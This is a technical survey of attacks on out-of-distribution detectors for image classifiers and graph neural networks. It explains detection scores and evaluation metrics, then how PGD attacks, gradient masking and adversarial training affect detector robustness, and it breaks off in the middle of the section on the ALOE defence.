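# Adversarial robustness of out-of-distribution detectors, and whether graph models can have certified guarantees

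## What an out-of-distribution detector does, and how a small change defeats it

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier built for ten kinds of object gives every image one of ten labels, often with high confidence, even if the image shows none of the ten. Developers add a detector so that unfamiliar inputs go to a person or a fallback system instead. Researchers have built detectors for images, text, speech and graphs.

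An *in-distribution* input comes from the same source as the training data, and any other input is an *outlier*. For each input x, the detector computes a *detection score* S(x), which should be high for in-distribution inputs and low for outliers. It accepts x if S(x) reaches a *threshold* and flags x otherwise. Developers cannot collect in advance every outlier that a deployed system will meet, so they usually set the threshold from in-distribution data alone, at a value that 95% of clean in-distribution inputs reach.

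Such a detector can make two errors. A *missed outlier* is an out-of-distribution input that scores above the threshold, and a *false alarm* is an in-distribution input that scores below it. Both happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both with road images. A slight change to a picture of a mailbox gets it past the detector, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. A slight change to a real stop sign makes the detector reject it, which prevents the correct action. The attacker has to stay within a *perturbation budget*, a limit small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. For images, the budget usually caps the change to each pixel value, for example at 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

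### Three scores

The commonest scores need no new training, because they use numbers that an ordinary classifier computes anyway. For K classes, its last layer outputs K real numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x), called logits. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest of these as a baseline score, the maximum softmax probability:

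$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The confidence score is misleading if read as a probability. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but a real digit still scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (3, 0, 0) and (10, 7, 7) both give a maximum of 0.91, although the second set is much larger. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argued that the overall size carries useful information, and their energy score keeps it:

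$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

This gives energy scores of 3.1 for the first set of logits and 10.1 for the second. The score is the negative of the energy, so a higher score indicates an in-distribution input. One of the paper's examples uses a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The softmax scores were almost the same, 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house-number photograph from another dataset, SVHN. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

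The third score goes back one layer, to the vector of features φ(x) from which the network computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the mean feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features spread around those means. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

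$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(x)=\max_c \; -(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. The name covers more than one detector, which matters when comparing published results. With the formula alone, Lee and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network missed 45.5% of SVHN images at the usual threshold. It missed 3.6% after they nudged every input towards a higher score before scoring it and combined the scores of several layers.

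### Measuring the errors

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs. The values 11.2 and 7.1 are the energy scores above, rounded, and the other eight are invented.

| Input type | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 12.1, 11.2, 10.4, 9.6, 8.3 |
| Outlier | 9.0, 7.9, 7.1, 6.2, 5.0 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier. Five inputs of each type make 25 pairs. The in-distribution input scores higher in every pair except the one where it scores 8.3 and the outlier scores 9.0, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

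FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept at least 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only five in-distribution inputs, the detector must accept all five, which puts the threshold at 8.3. It then also accepts one of the five outliers, which scores 9.0, so the FPR95 is 20%.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for detectors, points out that AUROC covers every threshold while FPR95 reflects a single one. The two metrics can rank detectors differently. On SVHN images, Liu and colleagues' energy score had a lower FPR95 than softmax (35.6% against 48.5%) but also a slightly lower AUROC (0.910 against 0.919). The table gives their averages over six outlier datasets, without any attack.

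| Score | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.0% | 0.909 | 80.4% | 0.755 |
| Energy | 33.0% | 0.919 | 73.6% | 0.796 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.1% | 0.933 | 54.0% | 0.841 |

So even unattacked detectors miss a third or more of outliers on these benchmarks, and an attacker starts from there.

Papers differ on which class they call positive. Liu and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, so a "false positive" is an accepted outlier. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats outliers as positive. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), links FPR95 to "false alarms", though under the definition used above, FPR95 counts missed outliers. Swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, but it changes the area under the precision-recall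 curve, another common measure.

### Why a small change moves the score

The simplest possible score is a weighted sum of pixel values, S(x) = w·x + b. If an attacker may change each value by at most e, the best way to raise the score is to add e wherever the weight is positive and subtract e wherever it is negative. Each pixel value then contributes e|wᵢ|, and the score rises by

$$e\sum_i |w_i|$$

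No other change within the budget raises the score more, and reversing every sign lowers it by the same amount. Pixels already at 0 or 1 leave a little less room for change.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If the average absolute weight is 0.02 and e is 8/255, the score can move by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93, though each value contributes only about 0.0006 on average. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation of adversarial attacks on the fact that the effect on the output grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one input stays fixed.

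Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If the weights are equal in size and the changes have random signs, the typical movement is 0.035, which is smaller by a factor of √3,072, or about 55. A detector can therefore pass a test with noisy images and still fail against a deliberately chosen perturbation.

The weight of 0.02 is an assumption, so 1.93 is an illustration and not a measurement. Still, it is large next to the gaps that matter. Liu and colleagues' two images scored 4.08 apart, and a threshold halfway between them would leave each only 2.04 from the line. In the ten-input example, with the threshold fixed at 8.3 as it would be in a deployed system, the damage looks like this:

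| | No attack | Outliers raised by 1.93 | Outliers raised, in-distribution inputs lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed outliers | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

If an evaluator recomputed FPR95 on the inputs in the last column, they would have to lower the threshold to 6.37 to keep all five in-distribution inputs. The reported FPR95 would then be 100%. It is worth checking in any paper whether the threshold comes from clean or attacked data.

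The calculation is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. They conjectured that deep networks also behave almost linearly around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that a clean image and its attacked version lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more pieces along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum of absolute weights therefore explains how tiny changes add up, but does not predict how far a deep network's score will move.

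The softmax score is also vulnerable, even though it flattens out close to 1. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) shows this flattening, whereas the energy score rises about one for one with the largest logit. The flattening squeezes the scores of outliers and in-distribution inputs together, as with the 0.99 and 1.0 above, so a very small change in score can be enough to hide an outlier. Real detectors do worse than the toy one. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports that changing outliers by at most 8/255 to raise their scores cut AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 0.038 for softmax and 0.032 for energy.

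### High confidence far from the data

Neural networks can also give high confidence to inputs that nobody has tampered with. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks whose units apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes an affine function (linear plus a constant) on each. For almost any input x, as a factor α grows, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. In that region each logit has the form α(v_k·x) + a_k, so the logit with the largest slope v_k·x exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, and the softmax probability of its class tends to 1.

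The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes v_k in any region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Dividing the logits by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, does not help because the gaps between them still grow without limit. Radial basis function networks, an older design, instead spread their confidence almost evenly over the classes when the input is far from the data.

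The theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values stop at 1. Hein and colleagues still tested the construction on images by scaling up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they projected the scaled images back into the valid range, the network's confidence still exceeded 95% on 99.9% of them.

Later work extends the result and partly fixes the overconfidence. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that several more elaborate uncertainty measures, including some that combine many ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values far from the data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that the proofs concern ReLU. When they tested a network with GELU, a smooth alternative, its output diverged from the target on both sides of the data, although the shape of a single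 GELU unit suggests that it should flatten on one side. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) limits confidence by replacing the last layer's fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, found that such networks can still be overconfident far from the data, and added a term that makes them maximally uncertain there.

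The theorem concerns inputs moved as far as necessary in almost any direction, whereas an attack in the sense of the previous section moves a given input only slightly, in a carefully chosen direction. A detector can withstand the first and fail against the second, as the Mahalanobis score does. Along a ray, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow in proportion to α (unless they become constant), so the squared distance to every class mean grows without limit and the score correctly falls. Yet Chen and colleagues found that small perturbations, limited to 1/255, defeat this score too.

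### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and each node has a feature vector, such as a list of the words in the paper. The outlier may be a single node in a large graph or a whole graph, such as a molecule.

A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's representation from its own features and those of its neighbours. In a simple version, one layer averages the vectors h_u of node v and its neighbours N(v), multiplies the average by a learned matrix W, and applies ReLU:

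$$h'_v=\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(W\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|+1}\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}h_u\right)$$

Other versions weight the neighbours unequally. A second layer repeats the step on the results, so a node's representation then depends on everything within two edges of it.

An attacker on a graph can change edges as well as features. Suppose a node has a single feature with value 2, and its three neighbours have values 1, 2 and 3, so the average over all four is 2. If the attacker adds an edge to a node with value 12, the average becomes 20/5 = 4, though no feature has changed. The same addition to a neighbourhood of 100 nodes (itself included) with an average of 2 would raise the average only to 2.1, so nodes with few neighbours are more exposed. An attacker can also leave a node alone and alter its neighbours. An edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.03.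 Budgets on graphs therefore count changed edges, features or nodes.

GNNs share this weakness far from the training data. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that modern GNNs are built on piecewise affine classifiers, and that an energy score computed from their logits can diverge towards maximal confidence under a severe distribution shift.

### Tested robustness and certificates

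If an attack on a detector fails, either no harmful perturbation exists within the budget or the attack was too weak to find one, and the test doesn't show which. As Chen and colleagues state formally, attacks give a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a stronger attack might find more. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, concluded that weak attacks had given earlier defences a "false sense of robustness".

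A *certificate* is a proof, for a given input, that no perturbation within the budget changes the detector's decision. Certificates give an upper bound on the worst-case error, since the detector can fail only on inputs without one. For the linear score, an input has a certificate if its score lies further from the threshold than e times the sum of absolute weights. With a threshold of 8.3 and the score able to move by at most 1.93, the outliers at 6.2 and 5.0 have certificates and the one at 7.1 does not.

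A certificate can guarantee that a detector's decision is stable even when the decision is wrong. At a budget of 1/255, the score can move by at most 0.24, so the detector provably still misses the outlier that scores 9.0 after any change within that budget.

For a deep network, the largest possible change in the detector's score usually can't be computed exactly, so a certification method computes an upper bound on it instead. If the bound is loose, the method will fail to certify some inputs that are robust. A graph budget allows only finitely many perturbations, but there can be too many to check one by one. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 possible edges, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to change exactly three of them, so a useful certificate has to cover all the perturbations without listing them.

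## How to attack a detector, and what attacks have found

An attack on a detector searches, within the budget, for the perturbation that moves an input's score furthest in the wrong direction. The result depends on several choices, so two papers can report very different robustness for the same detector.

### Inputs, budget and attacker

An evaluator first has to decide which inputs to change. *HALO* (2025) defines two attacks, written below with its score convention reversed so that high scores mean in-distribution. S is the detection score, τ is the threshold and ε is the perturbation budget.

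- For an in-distribution input x, find a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that S(x + δ) < τ. This causes a false alarm.
- For an outlier x, find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that S(x + δ) ≥ τ. The detector then misses the outlier.

A test can use the first attack, the second, or both at once. It needs outliers from several sources, because some are much easier to disguise than others. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered outliers to try to make a CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images, assign them to a chosen class. At a budget of 8/255, they succeeded with 5.1% of handwritten digits, 44.9% of ImageNet photographs and 87.9% of random-noise images.

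The budget limits changes to an image so that the content the attacker wants to preserve stays intact. Azizmalayeri and colleagues saw no perceptible difference in images after changes of 8/255, so a smaller limit on CIFAR images makes the test easier for the detector but no more realistic. Sehwag and colleagues point out that an attacker who starts from a noise image could ignore the budget, because noise has no content to preserve. They dropped the budget themselves in a test with printed custom signs, allowing unlimited changes inside a mask. A traffic-sign classifier classified 95.2% of these as the sign the researchers had chosen.

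The last choice is how much the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights and knows the defence, while a *black-box* attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Research usually assumes white-box access, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once someone learns how it works. Black-box attacks can still succeed. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service with 30 harmless images that it had rated "safe". Using about 3,000 queries on average, they got it to put every image into each of its four other categories, such as "explicit" and "gore".

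### Running PGD on the score

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the budget and takes many small steps. To raise an outlier's score, each step is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big)$$

and to lower the score of an in-distribution input, it is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big)$$

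The gradient ∇ₓS measures how fast the score rises with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range.

With a budget of 8, a pixel with value 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 may range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts at 100, moves in steps of 2 and the pixel's gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth. For a linear score, the attack could stop there because 108 is the best value. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the other pixels move, so a later step may lower this one again.

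Azizmalayeri and colleagues set the step size α to 2.5ε/N for an attack of N steps. A pixel can then move up to 2.5ε in total, which is enough to cross the allowed range of 2ε from one end to the other. At ε = 8/255, the step size is 2/255 for a 10-step attack and 0.2/255 for a 100-step attack.

An attack with too few steps makes a detector look more robust than it is. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues varied the number of steps from 1 to 100, the AUROC of two earlier defences levelled off after 10 steps, but that of their own defence, ATD, took 50. An evaluator should therefore increase the number until the AUROC stops falling, rather than copy it from another paper. Random restarts also strengthen the attack, because each run can get stuck in a different place and the evaluator keeps the most damaging result for each input. *RODEO* (2025) used 1,000 steps and 10 restarts, which takes 10,000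 gradient computations per input, compared with 10 for a single 10-step run.

The softmax score needs extra care. If p is the largest softmax probability, its derivative with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks to nothing as p approaches 1. For a very confident prediction the computer may round p to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, its sign is zero, and the image doesn't move at all. The attacker can avoid this by using a quantity that rises and falls with p but doesn't flatten:

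$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=f_k-\log\sum_{j\neq k}e^{f_j}$$

Here f_k is the logit of the predicted class. Chen and colleagues solve the problem differently. To lower a score, they minimise a cross-entropy loss that pushes the softmax output towards equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes and full confidence, the derivative of that loss with respect to the top logit is still 0.9.

Their attack on the Mahalanobis detector is less complete because it targets the formula that combines the scores of several layers but leaves out the small perturbation that the detector adds to each input before scoring it. An attack on the exact score might do more damage than they measured.

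### From scores to errors

A deployed detector has a fixed threshold, so the evaluator should set it once, on clean in-distribution data, and use it for every attack. The attack that raises outliers' scores then gives the rate of missed outliers, and the attack that lowers in-distribution inputs' scores gives the rate of false alarms. The two rates should be reported separately because these errors have different consequences, and a combined figure doesn't show which one the detector is prone to.

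FPR95 is misleading if the threshold drops with the scores of the attacked inputs, as in the ten-input example. That must have happened when Stoica and colleagues measured an attack that lowers in-distribution scores, because the softmax score's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.2% at 2/255 to 99.5% at 8/255 although the outliers hadn't changed. In deployment, this attack would cause false alarms, but the table doesn't include their rate. FPR95 isn't misleading for the attack that raises outlier scores, since the in-distribution inputs stay clean. Under that attack, the softmax detector missed 92.6% of outliers at 2/255 and 99.99% at 8/255.

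### Attacking the classifier instead of the detector

OSAD (open-set adversarial defence) adds denoising layers to a classifier and trains it on attacked in-distribution images, both to classify them and to reconstruct the clean images. Its developers tested its detection by attacking the classifier with perturbations meant to change the predicted class. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated this test on CIFAR-10 and then attacked the detection score. They used OpenMax, which adjusts the logits according to how typical an input is of each class.

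| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 41.9% | 0.813 |
| Detector | 77.7% | 0.544 |

Without any attack, the AUROC was 0.827. An attack that made the classifier wrong more than half the time barely changed it, so an evaluator who ran only that test would have called the detector robust. Attacking the detection score lowered the AUROC to 0.544, close to chance. That attack changed only in-distribution inputs. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the outliers as well, the AUROC fell to 0.251.

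Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, explicitly separate the two kinds of attack. They tested 16 *post-hoc* detectors, which need no new training, such as the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores. They attacked only the classifier and measured how well each detector distinguished the attacked images from clean ones. Most did badly. With PGD at 4/255 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the AUROC was 0.041 for softmax and 0.001 for energy, but 0.9995 for Mahalanobis.

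That last number doesn't show that the Mahalanobis detector is robust, because the attack didn't target the detector's score. The number fell to 0.49 when the researchers switched to DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the class. The softmax result rose from 0.04 to 0.61, probably because PGD keeps altering the input after the class has changed, until the classifier is more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one, while DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low.

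Studies also disagree about whether a detector should flag an attacked in-distribution image. In the tests by Lorenz and colleagues, a detector succeeds if it does. Chen and colleagues still count the image as in-distribution, because a small perturbation doesn't change what it shows, so they treat a flag as an error. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with perturbations of size 1/255 and found that the softmax detector flagged 10.8% of the attacked images, against the 5% of clean images that the threshold implies. They took the low figure as a good sign, but Lorenz and colleagues would count it as missing 89% of attacks. Both definitions are defensible, but results under one can't be compared with results under the other.

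Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing. The first uses strong attacks instead of single-step ones, the second uses larger models and datasets, the third adds a plan for dealing with countermeasures, and the fourth uses adaptive attacks and outliers altered to look in-distribution. They don't regard the fourth level as the ultimate goal for detectors, and recommend that every new detector at least pass through the first. But the fourth level is the relevant one for a detector that has to withstand an attacker, and the OSAD figures show how little the earlier levels can reveal about performance at the fourth.

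### Small budgets and one-sided tests

A small attack budget can expose a weak detector, but it is much less useful for showing that a detector is robust. Chen and colleagues attacked both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs with a budget of 1/255 and ten steps, and the AUROC of softmax on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.916 to 0.103. OSAD's AUROC fell from 0.535 at 4/255 to 0.251 at 8/255 when both kinds of input were attacked. ALOE, a defence from Chen and colleagues, kept an AUROC of 0.913 in their own test at 1/255. It scored 0.287 at 8/255 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained it for that budget and tested it on other outliers.

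A test that attacks only one kind of input can be just as misleading. ATOM is a defence trained on attacked outliers but not on attacked in-distribution images. On CIFAR-100, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.728 when they attacked the outliers to raise their scores, but only 0.089 when they attacked the in-distribution images to lower theirs. An attacker can therefore make such a detector reject nearly everything, which matters if the system behind it has to keep working.

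### Hidden gradients

PGD can also fail when the score is flat or jagged around an input, because the gradient then doesn't point towards the perturbation that would defeat the detector, even though it exists. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscation.

Sehwag and colleagues attacked a "confidence-calibrated" classifier, which learns to give equal probabilities to all classes on artificial outliers. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the detector missed 46.4% of attacked ImageNet images, and doubling the budget raised this only to 47.5%. Even when they removed the limit, the rate did not approach 100%. Without a limit, an attacker can replace the outlier with any CIFAR-10 image that the detector accepts, so a competent attack would always succeed, and the plateau was a failure of the attack. The researchers suspected that the gradients were uninformative but had no remedy, because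 the known methods for getting around hidden gradients replace a preprocessing step with a smoother one, and here the network itself hid the gradient.

An easy check on any attack is to run it with an unlimited perturbation budget. If it doesn't then succeed almost completely, its results at smaller budgets are weak evidence about the detector's robustness. Another check is to compare a direct attack with perturbations made against other detectors. The direct attack should do more harm because it uses the target's own gradient. If it does less, that gradient may be unreliable. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATD with perturbations made against seven other detectors. The most harmful set reduced ATD's AUROC to 0.865, while a direct attack reduced it to 0.693.

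Defences that add random noise before scoring make the gradient differ from one run to the next, but an adaptive attacker can average it over many runs. In their main tests of ROSS, a defence of this type, Stoica and colleagues attacked the underlying score rather than the defended one. They reported an averaged attack separately.

### What attacks do to undefended detectors

Azizmalayeri and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They attacked standard and defended detectors with PGD at 8/255, always targeting the detection score, and averaged the AUROC over eight outlier sets, from handwritten digits to photographs of birds. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for undefended detectors. The vision transformer is a large network pretrained on a much larger image collection. OpenGAN trains a network to tell real training data from artificial examples, using either pixels or another network's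 features.

| Detector | No attack | In-distribution lowered | Outliers raised | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer, OpenMax | 0.984 | 0.346 | 0.291 | 0.004 |
| OpenGAN, features | 0.971 | 0.473 | 0.425 | 0.266 |
| OpenGAN, pixels | 0.818 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

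The vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, the best detector on clean data, had an AUROC of 0.000 under attack. This means every attacked outlier scored as more in-distribution than every attacked in-distribution image, so any threshold that accepts even one of those images also accepts all the outliers. Reversing the detector's decisions would not help, because the reversed detector would be wrong on clean inputs and the attacker could reverse the direction of the attack.

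Of the transformer's two best-known scores, softmax degrades more when the attacker raises the scores of outliers, and Mahalanobis degrades more when the attacker lowers the scores of in-distribution images. A test that uses only one of these attacks could rank either method first, depending on the attack.

Attacking both in-distribution images and outliers is the harshest test because AUROC compares their scores in pairs. Suppose an in-distribution image scores g above an outlier, and the attacker can move either score by at most d. Attacking one image reverses the pair only if d is greater than g, while attacking both requires only that d be greater than g/2, which in effect doubles the budget. The two energy scores in the previous section were 4.08 apart. Moving one score toward the other by 1.93 leaves a gap of 2.15, and moving both toward each other by that amount leaves 0.22.

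Real attackers may not need to alter both outliers and legitimate images. Someone who wants to get an outlier past the detector has no reason to alter other people's images, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider the one-sided results more reasonable in practice. The two-sided figure is best read as a stress test. Even on the one-sided tests, every detector in the table did worse than chance.

Stoica and colleagues show in more detail how the damage grows with the attack budget. They used a smaller network, a ResNet-18, with 40-step PGD and six sets of outliers. Each attack changed either the in-distribution inputs or the outliers. The distance-to-boundary score, fDBD, estimates how far an input lies from the nearest class boundary.

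| Score, CIFAR-10 | Raised, 2/255 | Raised, 4/255 | Raised, 8/255 | Lowered, 2/255 | Lowered, 4/255 | Lowered, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.578 | 0.251 | 0.038 | 0.684 | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| Energy | 0.552 | 0.229 | 0.032 | 0.723 | 0.512 | 0.208 |
| fDBD | 0.695 | 0.435 | 0.179 | 0.762 | 0.589 | 0.355 |

Softmax is close to chance at 2/255, a quarter of the budget that caused the collapse described earlier. fDBD holds up better at every budget but falls below chance at 4/255 when the attacker raises the scores of outliers. On CIFAR-10, raising outliers' scores does more harm than lowering those of in-distribution images for all three detectors. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the order reverses for the energy detector, which falls to 0.052 when outliers' scores are raised and to 0.021 when in-distribution scores are lowered.

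### Earlier attacks, and larger models

These results confirm what smaller studies had found. In 2019 Sehwag and colleagues attacked ODIN, a detector that divides the logits by a large constant and slightly changes each input to raise the model's confidence before taking the maximum softmax probability. They set the threshold to accept 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images and reported the percentage of outliers that ODIN missed. ODIN caught more than 78% of the unmodified outliers in every set. After an attack at 8/255, it missed between 68.8% and 81.6% of the photographs and handwritten digits, and at 16/255 it missed at least 97.4% of them.

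ODIN missed none of the noise images at 8/255 with one network, but nearly all of them with another. The attack altered each outlier to make the network assign it to a randomly chosen class with high confidence. This did not target ODIN's score directly, but it had largely the same aim, because ODIN relies on low confidence to recognise outliers.

Researchers next attacked *Dirichlet-based* models, which are designed to express uncertainty. These models output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs a single set. This lets them, in principle, distinguish an image that resembles two known classes from one that resembles nothing in the training data. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) introduced attacks on these uncertainty estimates and found that the richer output did not protect models trained in the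 standard way. The attacks could make them confident about outliers and unsure about in-distribution inputs.

Using large models did not make detectors robust either. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested large vision transformers on the difficult task of telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, two sets of similar small photographs with different classes. It also tested CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP's detection score was the image's best match with any in-distribution class name minus its best match with any outlier class name. The attacks changed only the outlier images, altering pixel values by at most 1/255.

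| Score | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, outliers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to each class. It looks much more robust than the other scores here, but the test was fairly weak. Fort used 128 outliers and one fixed series of 30 steps, and estimated the score at the point where the largest pixel change reached 1/255. PGD would have used all its steps to search for the worst image within that limit. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked outliers at 8/255, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, the relative score still beat the plain one, but only by 0.361 to 0.279. The two tests also used different outliers, so the larger attack budget may not explain the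 whole change.

Fort also found that averaging the scores of several detectors helped, even when the attack targeted the average. Working at a lower resolution helped too. The transformer enlarges each CIFAR image to 384 × 384 pixels, which gives the attacker 442,368 values to change instead of the original 3,072. The benefit of lower resolution fits the explanation that many tiny changes add up.

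### Changes other than pixel noise

A detector that withstands small pixel changes can still fail against other alterations. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) let the attacker rotate, shift, resize or skew an image, adjust its colours, or generate a new one. The geometric changes have only five settings and the colour changes only four. The attack searches the settings with a random walk that favours those for which the detector scores the image as in-distribution. The walk uses only the detector's scores, so hidden gradients don't affect it.

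The table shows five of the tested detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and house numbers from SVHN as outliers. The generated images come from a network trained on SVHN, so they also show house numbers.

| Detector | Unchanged | Pixel noise | Geometry | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.581 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.096 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.488 |
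| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.566 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.630 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.616 |

All five detectors are almost perfect on unchanged images, so a standard benchmark could not separate them, but they differ widely under attack. SNGP, which constrains the network so that different inputs keep different features, resists colour changes but collapses under pixel noise. ATOM was trained on this kind of noise and is hardly affected by it, yet its score drops to 0.616 on generated images. CSI, which combines several scores from a network trained without class labels, performs best overall when the outliers are house numbers. When the outliers are photographs of faces, its score falls to 0.463 under pixel noise and 0.484 on generated images, so its lead depends on the outliers as well as the attack.

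A budget is harder to choose for text, because an attacker has to replace whole words and one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *$DA^3$* (2023), an attack on language models, reports both the percentage of words it changes and how similar the meaning remains. It also uses a stricter success rate. The usual rate counts every altered text that receives a wrong label, but this one excludes those that a softmax or Mahalanobis detector flags. When a classifier has a detector in front of it, an attack has to get past both, so a success rate measured on the classifier alone overstates the danger.

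## Training a detector to withstand perturbations

Most defences use *adversarial training*, which trains the detector to score perturbed inputs correctly. For each training input, an inner search, usually PGD, looks for the perturbation that maximises the model's loss. An outer update then changes the weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed inputs. The old perturbations become less effective once the weights change, so the search starts again with every batch. With ten PGD steps, an update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

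Researchers developed the method for classifiers, and a classifier trained with it is still a poor detector. Its training data contain no outliers, so its loss does nothing to stop an attacker from raising an outlier's score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.174 for the softmax score of such a classifier on CIFAR-10, with in-distribution inputs and outliers both attacked at 8/255.

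### ALOE

ALOE, the defence from Chen and colleagues, adds example outliers to the training and perturbs them too. If F_θ(x)_k is the softmax probability of class k and θ stands for the network's weights, the objective is

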